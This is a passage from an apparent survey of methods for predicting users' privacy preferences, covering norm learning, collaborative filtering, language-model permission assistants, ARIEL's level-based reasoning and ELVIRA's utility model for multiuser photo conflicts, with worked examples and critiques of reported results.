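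*Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2023) uses "norm" to mean a rule that governs one user's devices, which is narrower than a shared social expectation. Other devices can read these rules and plan around them, so if a user prohibits sharing at night, a service can wait until morning. An agent can also check the rules for contradictions and cite them when explaining its actions. However, a norm does not record how strongly the user feels, so mild reluctance and strong objection both become a prohibition. The paper's method also turns a strong preference for an action into an obligation to perform it. This seems wrong for sharing, since a user may be glad for friends to see her photos without wanting her agent to send them every one. A later version of the method uses permissions instead.

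Language-model agents can take any of these formats as text. In *EP-Mem* (2026), the agent reads a policy file in which the user defines each relationship. *EP-Mem* argues that only the user can define them, and that this is practical because people need detailed rules only for a small circle of close contacts. One prompt in *AgentSocialBench* (2026) gives the agent its user's closeness to each person and instructs it to apply the strictest of the recipients' rules to any group message. Another prompt lists what the agent may share, what it must not, and "acceptable abstractions" for sensitive topics. With this list, Nadia's agent might tell a colleague that she is away without saying where. The four formats in the table don't include this middle option unless someone adds it as a separate item.

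### Prediction from the user's own history

Kurtan and Yolum (2021), in *Assisting humans in privacy management*, present PELTE, an agent that recommends an audience for a new photo based on how its user shared earlier ones. Image-recognition software first gives each photo about 20 tags, such as "people" or "beach". For every tag, PELTE counts how many of the user's photos had it, and how many of those the user showed to family, to friends and to colleagues. When a new photo arrives, the agent adds up the counts for its tags and computes a score for each audience:

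score = (times the user showed these tags to the audience) / (times these tags appeared).

The agent gives a new tag the average counts of the known tags. It then compares the score with the user's average for that audience across all tags. It recommends sharing the photo if the score is higher by more than a small margin, and withholding it if the score is lower by more than that margin. Otherwise, it treats the user's history as inconclusive.

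Kurtan and Yolum give a sample in which a user has 95 photos tagged "people", 28 tagged "child" and four tagged "vacation". If this sample were the user's whole history, a new photo with all three tags would get the following results, with a margin of 0.01.

| Audience | Times shown | Score | User's average | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 58 of 127 | 0.457 | 0.390 | share |
| Friends | 14 of 127 | 0.110 | 0.110 | history inconclusive |
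| Colleagues | 13 of 127 | 0.102 | 0.077 | share |

The last row shows a weakness of the method. This user shared such photos with colleagues only about 10% of the time, but PELTE would still recommend sharing the new one with them, because 10% is above the user's average of 8%. Kurtan and Yolum compare scores with the average because people differ in how openly they share, so a score of 0.4 may mean "share" for someone whose average is 0.1. That is reasonable when the gap is large, but a gap of 0.025 seems too small to justify showing colleagues photos of the user's children. A minimum score for sharing would prevent this.

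When the history is inconclusive, as it is for friends in this example, PELTE uses a second table of tags, taken from photos that other people have shared with the user, and repeats the calculation. It gives more weight to photos from like-minded friends. It measures how like-minded a friend is by working out what it would have recommended for each of that friend's photos and checking how often the friend made the same choice. For a new user, it starts by treating all friends as equally like-minded. This evidence is probably biased towards sharing, because it excludes the photos that friends kept from the user.

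The researchers tested PELTE on about 7,000 Flickr photos, half of them private, divided among 59 simulated users. With four past photos per user and no help from the network, it labelled about 70% of new photos correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. With 25 past photos it reached 85%, close to the 83% to 87% of earlier classifiers trained on one large pool of photos. It recognised about 95% of private photos, which implies that it also labelled roughly a quarter of the public ones as private. The network helped most when users had few past photos. With three per user, it raised accuracy from just under 70% to almost 80%.

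These figures are limited evidence about personal preferences. Outside raters labelled the photos by imagining that they owned them, and the simulated users adopted those labels, so in most of the tests every user had the same idea of privacy. In one test, Kurtan and Yolum gave some users the opposite preferences. When these users made up half of the network, weighting friends by similarity improved the network's predictions by 30%. Each photo was labelled only public or private, so nobody has tested whether PELTE can tell friends from colleagues. Its accuracy also depends on consistent tags, and fell to 65% when the tags came from the people who had posted the photos.

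### Prediction from similar users

Online shops use collaborative filtering to recommend products based on what similar customers bought. The same technique can fill gaps in a user's privacy preferences with the answers of people who agree with that user on other questions. In *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023) use it to write rules for devices such as smart speakers. They express each preference as a number from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval). They measure the distance between two users by adding up the differences between their answers to the questions both have answered.

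Suppose an agent wants to know whether Nadia would let app developers have her voice recordings.

| User | Location to family | Location to manufacturer | Voice recordings to app developers | Separation from Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 1 | −1 | unknown | |
| Omar | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Priya | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tom | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If the agent uses the two nearest users, it averages Omar's −1 and Priya's −0.5 and predicts −0.75. Averaging all three would give about −0.17, which is close to neutral.

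The agent then turns the number into a norm. With fixed thresholds of −0.25 and 0.25, Nadia's −0.75 becomes a prohibition. A prediction between the thresholds produces no norm, and the agent has to do something else, such as ask her. Serramia and colleagues also describe thresholds that depend on a confidence score c between 0 and 1, which falls if the chosen users are far from Nadia or disagree with each other:

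- prohibit if the prediction is at or below −1 + c/3
- permit if the prediction is at or above 1 − 2c/3

If both considerations have equal weight, Nadia's prediction has a confidence of 0.625. The threshold for a prohibition is then about −0.79, so her prediction of −0.75 falls just short and the agent creates no norm. The threshold for a permission is only about 0.58, so a prediction of +0.75 with the same confidence would let the agent share without asking. An agent that handles personal data should surely require a stronger prediction to permit sharing than to prohibit it, because it cannot take back a disclosure.

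Serramia and colleagues ran a test with the smart-speaker survey, in which 1,737 people had rated how acceptable various disclosures were on a scale from 1 to 5. They hid some of the answers of 347 people and predicted them from the rest. The predictions were off by 0.60 points on average, compared with 1.04 when using the average answer of all respondents and 1.61 when guessing at random. Even for the 100 people with the most varied answers, the error was 0.75. Confidence in a prediction depended mostly on how much the similar users agreed with each other, and little on how similar they were to the target user.

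The norms themselves did less well with real users. Each of 47 people rated three predicted norms and three with random outcomes, and the predicted ones closed only 24% of the gap between the random norms' ratings and a perfect score. Serramia and colleagues think that even norms based on people's true preferences would not get a perfect score, because ratings vary and people bring in outside considerations. Still, this is a modest improvement over random norms for rules that a device would follow without asking the user.

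Collaborative filtering of this kind does not use the meaning of the questions, so it works for any device but cannot use similarities between situations. In *Privacy-Enhanced AI Assistants Based on Dialogues and Case Similarity*, Zhan, Sarkadi and Such (2023) draw on both similar users and similar scenarios, and add a dialogue in which the user can give feedback.

### Combining both for AI agents

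Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, combine the user's own history with other people's, aiming to build an assistant that decides whether an AI agent may pass the user's data to a tool, such as a travel-booking service. They started with a vignette study, in which 205 participants in the United States responded to short fictional scenarios. Each participant imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about permissions with "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". Five of the questions included data that the task did not need. Before the permission questions, participants answered questions about their attitudes to privacy, which tends to make people more cautious.

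Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment, but only 22.2% of those about finance. Within travel, they chose it for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar and 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, which held their passport scans. People under 25 chose it more often than people over 55 (35.0% against 25.5%), as did people who knew AI tools well. Participants were warier when the agent mistakenly asked for data it didn't need as well as necessary data. In that case, 25.6% never chose "always share", compared with 17.2% when it asked only for necessary data.

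Prediction is feasible because individual participants were fairly consistent. About 85% of them gave the same answer, allow or deny, to every request about entertainment or smart homes, but only 32% to 44% did so for shopping, finance and travel. Participants also resembled each other. Among pairs who had answered the same questions, about 70% had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types.

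Wu and colleagues built two predictors and combined them. The first uses in-context learning. Its prompt assigns OpenAI's o3-mini language model the role of a permission assistant and describes the user's age, education, gender, AI use and attitudes to privacy. It then lists the user's past decisions, each with the query, the type of data and the tool. The model returns a decision on the new request and a confidence score. It can also handle types of data that nobody has asked about.

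The second predictor is a form of collaborative filtering. It treats users and requests as points in a network, with a link for each known decision. Each point has a list of numbers, which the predictor repeatedly averages with those of its neighbours. To score how likely a user is to agree to a request, it multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The combined version adds the most confident of these predictions, which cover 35% of requests, to the language model's prompt as extra examples. Adding the less confident ones as well made the results worse.

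| | Accuracy on all decisions | Accuracy when confident | Share of decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| In-context learning | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Both combined | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The 94.4% accuracy applies only to the requests the assistant decides itself, about 26 in every 100, and it would get one or two of those wrong. The user decides the other 74.1%. Collaborative filtering by itself was slightly more accurate when confident, and covered slightly more requests. The combination is still useful because collaborative filtering cannot handle new types of data. The combination also made fewer dangerous errors than in-context learning alone, approving 15.2% of the requests that users had refused instead of 17.9%.

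The test was easier than real use would be because it included only "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the cases where people had wanted the agent to ask again. On average, "always" and "never" made up less than half of all answers. Of the 7,563 decisions tested, 5,244 were approvals, so a program that approved everything would have been right 69.3% of the time, compared with the assistant's 85.1%. Without any of the user's past decisions, the assistant was right only 66.9% of the time, though it did refuse about 70% of what users refused.

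Decisions from one to four earlier queries raised the assistant's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, to 77.7%, and the full history of four to 16 queries raised it to 85.1%. But people who shared freely in some domains and not in others remained hard to predict, and for one of them the assistant was right only 49% of the time. The assistant was too strict with sensitive data, refusing 87.5% of the requests for payment details that users had allowed. It was most permissive in the social domain, where it approved 23.3% of the requests that users had refused. These wrong approvals matter because photos and messages also affect other people, whose wishes the study did not cover.

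### Users without a history

A new user has no past decisions to learn from, which recommender-system researchers call the cold start problem. PELTE handles this by imitating the user's friends. In *Learning Privacy Rules Cooperatively in Online Social Networks* (Kepez and Yolum, 2016), a user's agent asks other users' agents how they would classify a post. It gives another agent a point whenever that agent's answer matches a decision the user has already made, and weights the agents' votes by their points. In a small simulation with six other agents, it learned which ones to trust within a few rounds. SoSharP, which recommends policies for group photos, relies on crowd-sourced training data instead.

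A language model's general knowledge is another possible starting point. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) ask a model to estimate a new user's trade-offs in familiar units, such as how much the user would pay to save an hour of travel. They convert the answers into a first guess about the user's preferences and update it with each choice the user makes. On seven datasets about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, using this first guess improved predictions of a user's first choice by 5 to 40 percentage points over starting without one. The method was never significantly worse than in-context learning and was up to 18 points more accurate.

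The model's first guess predicted preferences about as well as survey data from 6 to 40 people, by a measure that penalises confident mistakes. But on most of the datasets, it did almost as well when the model was given no information about the user. So it mainly captured what people in general want, and predictions for a new user with unusual preferences would still be poor. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked the model for a plausible range for each estimate, the ranges were far too narrow, and they had to widen them about 16-fold. None of the data concerned privacy, where there is often no price to anchor the estimates. For such cases, the method has the model rate each option from −100 to 100, which is probably harder to do consistently.

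### Users who share too much by mistake

All of these methods assume that past decisions show what the user wants. Kepez and Yolum describe Alice, who plans a surprise visit to Bob and Carol in New York. She hides her travel posts from them but forgets to hide the one she makes at the Statue of Liberty. An agent that had learned from her earlier posts could have warned her, but one trained on that mistake may repeat it. To test the effect of such lapses, the researchers randomly reversed some of their simulated users' decisions. With one decision in ten reversed, the best of five learning methods still reached about 90% accuracy, while most of the others fell below 85%.

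Random lapses are easier to handle because they partly cancel out as the history grows, but many real mistakes go in one direction. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants who wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data shared it about 78% of the time. An agent could score high for accuracy by learning to repeat this mistake. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) found evidence of this problem in 14,682 decisions about phone permissions. Giving language models a user's short statement of preferences improved their agreement with that user, but following the statements strictly could lead to less safe decisions because users tend to grant too much access.

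As a remedy, *Automating privacy decisions* (2023) suggests that when someone departs from their recorded preferences, the agent should ask whether they want to update them. This would catch Alice's slip, but not a habit she has never thought about. Serramia, Criado and Luck propose predicting each norm again after some time and, if the result has changed, either updating the norm or asking the user. But the new prediction is based on other people's answers, so it could change because they have become more relaxed about sharing, even if the user has not.

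### The cost of pooling preferences

Collaborative filtering needs many people's preferences in one place, and those preferences can themselves be sensitive. A list of what someone hides, and from whom, reveals a lot about their health, relationships and fears. *Automating privacy decisions* discusses federated learning, in which each device trains a model on its own data and shares only the model. This is safer than sending everyone's preferences to a central server, but the trained models can still leak personal data.

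Kepez and Yolum see the same problem in agents that exchange privacy rules, so their agents ask only for a verdict on a particular post. But the question reveals the post. If Alice's agent asks Bob's agent who should see a photo from New York, it tells Bob's agent what she is hiding from Bob. PELTE avoids this by using only photos that its user can already see, and ARIEL by using only its own user's past decisions.

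An agent that keeps all data on the user's side cannot use the patterns that a platform can find across millions of people. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) suggests that users could volunteer anonymised summaries of their preferences, without sharing the raw data or putting a company in control. How detailed these summaries should be is an open problem. A coarse summary may not identify anyone, but it may be too vague to help find the few people who share an unusual user's preferences.

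## How language models judge what a user would share

A language model can judge a disclosure without data on other people's preferences, because its training text contains much about what people find acceptable. It is less clear what its prompt should include. Designers have tried including general norms, a statement in the user's own words, and the user's past decisions.

### General norms compared with past decisions

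Flemings and colleagues compared norms with past decisions using two existing surveys. One asked about smart-home assistants, for example whether the assistant's provider may share the content of someone's emails with their partner. The other asked about students' data, for example whether a professor may tell parents the grades of a student who is doing badly. They took 500 people from the first survey and 302 from the second, treated 60 of each person's answers as past decisions, and had language models predict 10 others, for a total of 5,000 new requests about smart homes and 3,020 about education.

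They scored the predictions with F1, which combines two measures. For approvals, precision is the share of the model's approvals that the user also approved. Recall is the share of the user's approvals that the model also approved. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a user would approve 40 of 100 requests, and an agent approves 50, including 35 of those 40. Its precision is 35/50 = 0.70, its recall is 35/40 = 0.875, and its F1 is about 0.78. For refusals, F1 is about 0.82. An agent that refuses everything gets an approval F1 of zero, so the score is useful when users refuse most requests. But F1 gives wrong disclosures and needless refusals equal weight, although only the disclosures are irreversible.

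The table has GPT-5's scores, multiplied by 100.

| Information in GPT-5's prompt | Smart home: approvals | Smart home: refusals | Education: approvals | Education: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms or history | 27.1 | 78.3 | 62.9 | 55.6 |
| A list of general norms | 58.4 | 71.1 | 51.2 | 69.2 |
| The user's 60 past decisions | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.0 | 82.9 |

GPT-5 did much better with past decisions than with norms, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first row, GPT-5 relied on its own knowledge of norms. Its refusal score for smart homes was no better than the 78.6 it would have got by refusing everything. The norms in the second row came from the original analyses of the surveys and included rules such as not sharing data with neighbours. They improved the approval score for smart homes but lowered it for education.

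*CIDER* found a similar gap with newer models. All 60 of its scenarios describe disclosures that break a general norm, yet its 169 participants accepted about half of the versions they saw. Each scenario has nine versions, and people accepted the vaguest, anonymous one 74% of the time and the most detailed one, which included a name, 29% of the time. GPT-5.4 predicted 61.9% of answers correctly without any history and 72.5% with the person's answers to six earlier scenarios. Some of this improvement came from knowing how permissive the person was, since GPT-5.4 still reached 65.9% when it saw only the yes and no answers without the content of the earlier scenarios.

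Models sometimes gave norms more weight than a participant's history. In one scenario, a coach tells a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. GPT-5.4 predicted that a participant would reject all nine versions of this scenario because coaches have a duty of confidentiality. The participant had accepted all nine, though the athlete might well prefer that they be rejected.

Norms are more useful for predicting what people think on average than what a particular person thinks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), 13 language models and 677 people rated how private texts were. The models came close to the average human rating but agreed less well with individuals. People also need to check norms that come from a model. *PrivacyAlign* criticises a set of model-written labels that treat an applicant's therapy attendance and anxiety scores as necessary for an admissions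 committee to know.

### What users say about themselves

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, by Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, tests how much a user's written statement helps a language model decide on phone permissions. The 307 participants, from the United States and Britain, spent a median of only about eight minutes describing how comfortable they were with sharing and whom they trusted. They then decided whether to grant requests from 14 well-known apps, such as a request to access their contacts to find friends.

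GPT-4o agreed with 66.5% of these decisions without the statements and 70.4% with them. Mistral Medium 3's agreement rose from 67.4% to 69.9%. The average gains were small, but changes for individual participants ranged from a rise of 55 percentage points to a fall of 33. The participants with the largest gains had written strong statements and acted on them, for instance by granting every permission to get an app's full functionality. Some of those with the largest drops had also written strong statements but then did the opposite of what they wrote.

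Groschupp and colleagues also added eight of each participant's decisions to the prompt, but agreement did not improve. The model wrongly approved fewer requests but wrongly refused more. Eight decisions may be too few to show the benefit that past decisions had in the other studies. In *CIDER*, one earlier scenario with nine answers raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 3.5 points, while six scenarios raised it by 10.6 points.

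Agreement with a person's first decision is also an imperfect target. Participants allowed 45% of the requests that the researchers considered clearly unnecessary. In 611 cases where GPT-4o had disagreed with a participant about whether to allow access, the participant saw the model's decision and its reasons. Participants changed their minds and agreed with the model in 49% of these cases. The rate was 60% when they had allowed access and the model had refused it, and 27% when they had refused and the model had allowed it. The researchers cannot tell how often the model was right and how often it was merely persuasive.

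Small models may not follow even an explicit rule. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* measured how often a model behaved the same with and without the user's policy when the policy required it to withhold something. Gemma 3 4B behaved the same in 74% of these cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 51%. The measure overstates the harm for Qwen because it includes requests the model would have refused anyway. Qwen shared only 2% to 7% of what it should have withheld, while Gemma shared 35% to 41%.

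General attitudes are an even weaker guide than statements about permissions. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) had nine models answer questions about data sharing as if they were each of 1,000 participants from earlier studies. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of the real answers when given a person's privacy attitudes and experience with AI. This figure is not comparable with the yes-or-no accuracies above, because most answers were on four- or five-point scales. But across the models, this information improved accuracy by only about three percentage points over no information about the person.

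The models often predicted people's answers less accurately from their attitudes alone than from their experience with AI alone. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the "privacy paradox", in which people who say they are worried about privacy share their data anyway. People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict, perhaps because the models treated experience as a sign that they would share freely.

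*PrivacyReasoner* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses people's comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, to predict how each of them would react to privacy news. GPT-4o-mini first turns a user's old comments into short statements about the user's experiences, awareness, personality, background and culture. For a new post, the system selects the relevant statements and writes a comment the user might have written. GPT-4o then labels the real and simulated comments with any of 14 concerns, such as invasive monitoring or lack of informed consent.

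The labels matched with an average F1 of 0.473 across the 14 concerns, against 0.335 for a prompt with no information about the user. A simpler method that looked up and summarised the user's most similar old comments scored 0.449, so the elaborate profile added little. Tu and colleagues also predict what worries people, which is different from what they would share, since someone who complains about tracking may still use an app that tracks them.

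A language model can also write the user's statement. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), a model summarises a person's past answers in a short description, which the system tests against those answers and revises to predict them better. Across five datasets, the descriptions improved accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points over a model with no personal information, reaching up to 87% on the smart-home survey. Using them instead of listing the answers also made prompts 80% to 95% shorter. These results suggest that written statements are weak mostly because of how people describe themselves, since a short text can work well when it is based on their choices. The user can also read the description and correct it.

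### How ARIEL reasons from past decisions

When a prompt only lists past decisions, the model has to work out how they apply to a new request, and the reasons it gives may not reflect how it reached its answer. Flemings and colleagues designed ARIEL, which combines a language model with fixed rules, to look for past decisions that logically settle the new request.

Before any request arrives, the language model sorts the possible values of each contextual-integrity parameter into levels. The data subject is always the same, so it needs no levels. For the other four parameters, level 1 is the safest: the least sensitive data, the sender with the most authority to share it, the most trusted recipient, or the most relevant purpose with the strongest safeguards. For one user's data types, level 1 was public information, level 4 was contact information and social connections, and level 6 was health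 data.

The model bases the levels on the user's own decisions, and uses general norms where those decisions provide no evidence. For example, if a user approved a disclosure to their parents but refused the same disclosure to friends, the model puts parents on a safer level than friends.

When a request arrives, ARIEL retrieves past requests that differ from it in at most one parameter. It would not compare giving a bank a social security number to open an account with giving a tax official the same number to file a return, because both the recipient and the purpose differ. For each past request that it keeps, the language model assigns levels to the two values that differ. ARIEL then applies two rules:

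- If the user refused the past request, and the new one is at the same level or a riskier one, refuse.
- If the user approved the past request, and the new one is at the same level or a safer one, approve.

Suppose a bank asks for part of a user's US social security number to open an account, and the user once gave the same bank the full number for the same purpose. If the partial number is on level 3 and the full number is on level 4, the second rule allows the request. The table shows that the rules do not apply in every direction.

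| Past decision | New request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| approved the full number | partial number | approve |
| refused the partial number | full number | refuse |
| approved the partial number | full number | no inference |
| refused the full number | partial number | no inference |

Several past requests may apply at once, so ARIEL counts each inference as a vote. For example, a restaurant might ask for a user's phone number to complete a booking.

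| Past request | Difference | User's decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| card details, to the restaurant, to complete a booking | more sensitive data | approved | approve |
| phone number, to a trusted hairdresser, to complete a booking | more trusted recipient | refused | refuse |
| phone number, to the restaurant, to send offers | less relevant purpose | refused | none |
| phone number, to a hotel, to send offers | two parameters | refused | not compared |

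The vote is tied at one each, so ARIEL escalates the request to the user. It also escalates when no past request applies. Otherwise it follows the majority, although Flemings and colleagues note that a more cautious version could escalate whenever the votes conflict.

The rules are easy to check, but they depend on the levels. Two values on the same level count as interchangeable. With the data levels described above, a user who let a recipient have their phone number could be taken to approve giving that recipient a list of their friends, because both are on level 4. The levels also stay the same for every recipient, so they cannot represent a user whose ordering changes with the recipient. Flemings and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks their income is more sensitive than their social security number when dealing with a parent, but less sensitive when dealing with a friend.

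### Where the 40.6% improvement comes from

Flemings and colleagues report that ARIEL cuts the error in approval judgements by up to 40.6%. This figure comes from GPT-5 on the education survey, where approval F1 was 74.4 for in-context learning with the option to answer "undetermined" and 84.8 for ARIEL. Error, measured as 100 minus F1, fell from 25.6 to 15.2. But the two methods answered very different numbers of requests.

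| Method, with GPT-5 on the education survey | Requests answered | Approval F1 |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 3,020 | 74.0 |
| In-context learning, with "undetermined" allowed | 2,961 | 74.4 |
| ARIEL | 1,603 | 84.8 |
| In-context learning, on the requests ARIEL answered | 1,603 | 82.0 |
| In-context learning, on the requests ARIEL escalated | 1,417 | 65.3 |

Plain in-context learning scored 82.0 on the 1,603 requests that ARIEL answered, so ARIEL's rules cut the error by about 16%. ARIEL scored 10.8 points higher than plain in-context learning did on all requests, but 8 of those points come from choosing which requests to answer. The remaining gain varied between models. When both methods were scored on the same requests, ARIEL raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the education survey from 78.7 to 84.1, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the smart-home survey only from 86.5 to 86.6.

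It is still valuable to choose well which requests to escalate to the user, because a wrong disclosure is worse than a question. ARIEL escalated the requests that were hardest for in-context learning, while GPT-5 on its own answered "undetermined" for only 59 of the 3,020 requests. But ARIEL escalated 47% of the education requests and 24% of the smart-home ones, and the methods it was compared with all answered more. A fairer comparison would be with a language model that answered the same number of requests as ARIEL, starting with those where its confidence was highest. Wu and colleagues' assistant uses confidence in this way.

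Groschupp and colleagues tried a setting in which GPT-4o needed 100% confidence to act on an approval but only 50% to act on a refusal. It decided 64% of requests and never approved one that the participant had refused. However, 30% of its decisions were refusals of something the participant had allowed. The study's error rates imply that the model refused about 65% of all requests before the confidence thresholds applied, so this setting probably carries out nearly every refusal and leaves nearly every approval to the user.

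ARIEL can also show which past decisions a judgement is based on, whereas in-context learning became less accurate when the models were asked to write out their reasoning before answering. Shortening the history also reduced ARIEL's performance less. On the smart-home survey with Gemini 2.5 Pro, cutting the past decisions from 60 to 20 lowered its approval F1 by 3.4%, compared with 8.8% for in-context learning with "undetermined" allowed. However, ARIEL finds fewer comparable requests in a short history and escalates more.

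Small models gained the most. With Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a user's own device, approval F1 on the education survey rose from 63.4 to 80.4. Flemings and colleagues do not report how well in-context learning with Gemma did on only the requests that ARIEL answered, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from ARIEL selecting which requests to answer.

Models released since these tests may make better use of a user's history, because in *CIDER* the more capable models improved more consistently when given extra scenarios. But Flemings and Annavaram found that larger models and more reasoning effort made almost no difference when the models were given only people's attitudes and experience, so a better model still needs good evidence about its user.

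### Contradictory and changing preferences

Flemings and colleagues examined 20 of ARIEL's errors. Ten came from badly ordered levels, often because a recipient such as "housemate" appeared only once or twice in the user's history. Five came from putting a value on the wrong level. The other five came from contradictory decisions by the user, which cause trouble for any method that learns from past decisions.

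In one of those five, a user refused to let a finance add-on for a voice assistant have their bank details to make transactions, but accepted the disclosure when the request had no stated purpose. ARIEL treats a request as riskier when its purpose is removed, so it predicted that the user would refuse the second request too. The user may have answered carelessly. Or mentioning transactions could have made them think about losing money, which would make their answers reasonable and ARIEL's ordering wrong. Flemings and colleagues say the fundamental difficulty is telling these two kinds of error apart. They suggest that the agent should detect contradictions and usually ask the user about them.

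Fawaz and colleagues also found that their descriptions predicted some people's decisions better than others', partly depending on how consistent those decisions were. They recommend that when a user's decisions conflict, the agent point out the conflict and ask a specific question about it. This seems better than repeating the original request, because the user may not have noticed the conflict.

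Survey answers and real settings can conflict too. Groschupp and colleagues asked some participants which permissions they had granted on their own phones. The participants had also decided on 472 of these permissions in the study, and they allowed 77% of them there. The other 23% may reflect a change of mind, a forgotten setting or a less careful answer in one of the two places. An agent that had only the phone's settings would treat all 472 as approvals.

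Preferences also change over time, and ARIEL has no way to detect this. It gives an approval from years ago the same vote as a refusal from yesterday. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, propose an agent that starts without knowing the user's preferences and revises its beliefs after each piece of feedback. Feedback can be explicit, such as an instruction not to use the user's location, or implicit, such as rephrasing a question to make it less specific. The agent updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

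new belief in a preference ∝ probability of the feedback given that preference × old belief.

Bayesian updating handles uncertainty well, but on its own it can be slow to detect a change in the user's preferences. Suppose an agent starts with even odds that its user is open, approving 80% of requests, or reserved, approving 20%. Each approval multiplies the odds of "open" by four, so after ten approvals they are about a million to one. If the user then becomes reserved and refuses everything, the agent will wrongly favour sharing until ten refusals bring the odds back to even. Giving older decisions less weight would shorten the delay, but would also discard evidence about preferences that had stayed the same.

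Flemings and colleagues suggest that the agent could occasionally ask the user to confirm a decision it could have made itself. It is hard to say how often, because they know of no public dataset that follows people's privacy preferences over time. *CIDER* collected each participant's answers in a single session. Fawaz and colleagues found that their descriptions of people in one survey reproduced the overall pattern of answers in another survey a few years apart, but did worse when the gap was nearly a decade. An individual's preferences can change much faster, for example after a divorce or a new job.

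## Combining values and personal benefit in one recommendation

A user's values and sharing preferences can favour different audiences for the same photo. Someone may want many friends to see a flattering group photo, but also care about accommodating the others in it, who would prefer a smaller audience. An agent that has recorded both facts needs a rule for combining them. The most fully worked-out rule comes from *ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021), which describes an agent for resolving multiuser privacy conflicts. Every co-owner of a photo has one of these agents. The uploader's agent collects a score for each possible audience from the other agents, adds up the scores and recommends one audience to everyone.

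The design follows an outline in *Towards a Value-driven Explainable Agent for Collective Privacy* (Mosca, Such and McBurney, 2020) that treats uploaders and co-owners alike. On most social networks, only the uploader chooses the audience. A co-owner who objects can only remove their tag or ask the uploader to take the photo down, and by then people may have seen it.

### What a user gains or loses from an audience

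ELVIRA represents a sharing policy as a maximum network distance and a minimum closeness, like Nadia's ⟨1, 3⟩ in the earlier beach-photo example. A policy proposed for a group photo would let only people who meet both limits for every co-owner see the photo. For example, if the policy for a photo of Alice and Charlie were ⟨2, 3⟩, a close friend of Alice who is four links away from Charlie would not see it.

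The agent also needs to know which policy each co-owner would choose alone. A system such as PELTE could predict this from the co-owner's earlier photos, but its mistakes would carry over into the recommendation.

Mosca and colleagues assume that people gain when someone they want to reach can see the photo, and lose when that person cannot see it or when someone they want to keep out can. Based on these assumptions, ELVIRA measures how good an audience is for one user with a utility, u, the sum of contributions from each person in four groups.

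| Person affected | Contribution to the user's utility |
|---|---|
| wanted, and can see the photo | + i/d |
| wanted, but cannot see the original | − α × i/d |
| not wanted, but can see the photo | app × i/d |
| not wanted, and cannot see the original | app × β × i/d |

Here i is the person's closeness to the user and d is their distance. The last group contains only people whom another co-owner wanted to include. The number app, short for appreciation, ranges from −1, for a user who would rather show the photo to too few people than too many, to +1, for a user with the opposite preference.

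The constants α and β depend on what people outside the audience see. If they see nothing, α is 1 and β is 0, so the last row disappears. ELVIRA can also give them a blurred or cropped copy if at least one co-owner wanted them to see the photo. In that case, α and β are between 0 and 1, so excluding a wanted viewer is a smaller loss, and an unwanted viewer has a small effect even when excluded from the original.

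The appreciation term does not follow the third assumption. For a user with app = +1, an unwanted viewer adds as much utility as a wanted one at the same closeness and distance. The term is also a single number for the whole photo, so a user cannot tell the agent that they would welcome a few more friends but not their manager.

Weighting by closeness can also understate the harm of a disclosure. Mosca and Such justify the weighting with survey evidence that including or excluding people has a larger effect when the relationship is closer. This makes sense for an embarrassing photo that reaches someone's mother, but less so for a user who is hiding from a stalker or looking for a new job. The stalker and the current employer probably have low closeness scores, so the formula would treat a disclosure to either of them as a small loss.

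### The photo of Alice, Bob and Charlie

In ELVIRA's main example, Alice wants to post a photo of herself with her friends Bob and Charlie. Alice prefers the policy ⟨2, 2⟩, Bob ⟨1, 3⟩ and Charlie ⟨3, 4⟩. If they cannot have their preferred policy, Alice and Charlie would rather share too little (app = −1) and Bob would rather share too much (app = +1).

The agent considers these three policies and one compromise, ⟨2, 3⟩. Each can come with or without a blurred copy for the people left out, which makes eight options. The compromise would show the photo to the three friends and three other people, D, G and I. It would leave out E and F, whom Alice wanted to include.

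An earlier version of the example has closeness figures for everyone involved. With those figures, sharing only the original photo under ⟨2, 3⟩ has the following utilities.

| User | Wanted and included | Wanted but excluded | Not wanted but included | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob 5, Charlie 4, D 3, G 5, I 4.5 | E 2, F 3 | none | 21.5 − 5 = 16.5 |
| Bob | Alice 5, Charlie 3, D 3, G 5 | none | I 4 | 16 + 4 = 20 |
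| Charlie | Alice 4, Bob 3, G 4, I 5 | none | D 3.5 | 16 − 3.5 = 12.5 |

In Bob's row, exactly the audience he asked for would give him 16, but the compromise gives him 20, because a positive appreciation makes I's access count as a benefit. The formula therefore ranks another audience above Bob's own choice. That may be right if he meant his choice only as a minimum, but it is odd given that the agent calls that choice his preferred policy.

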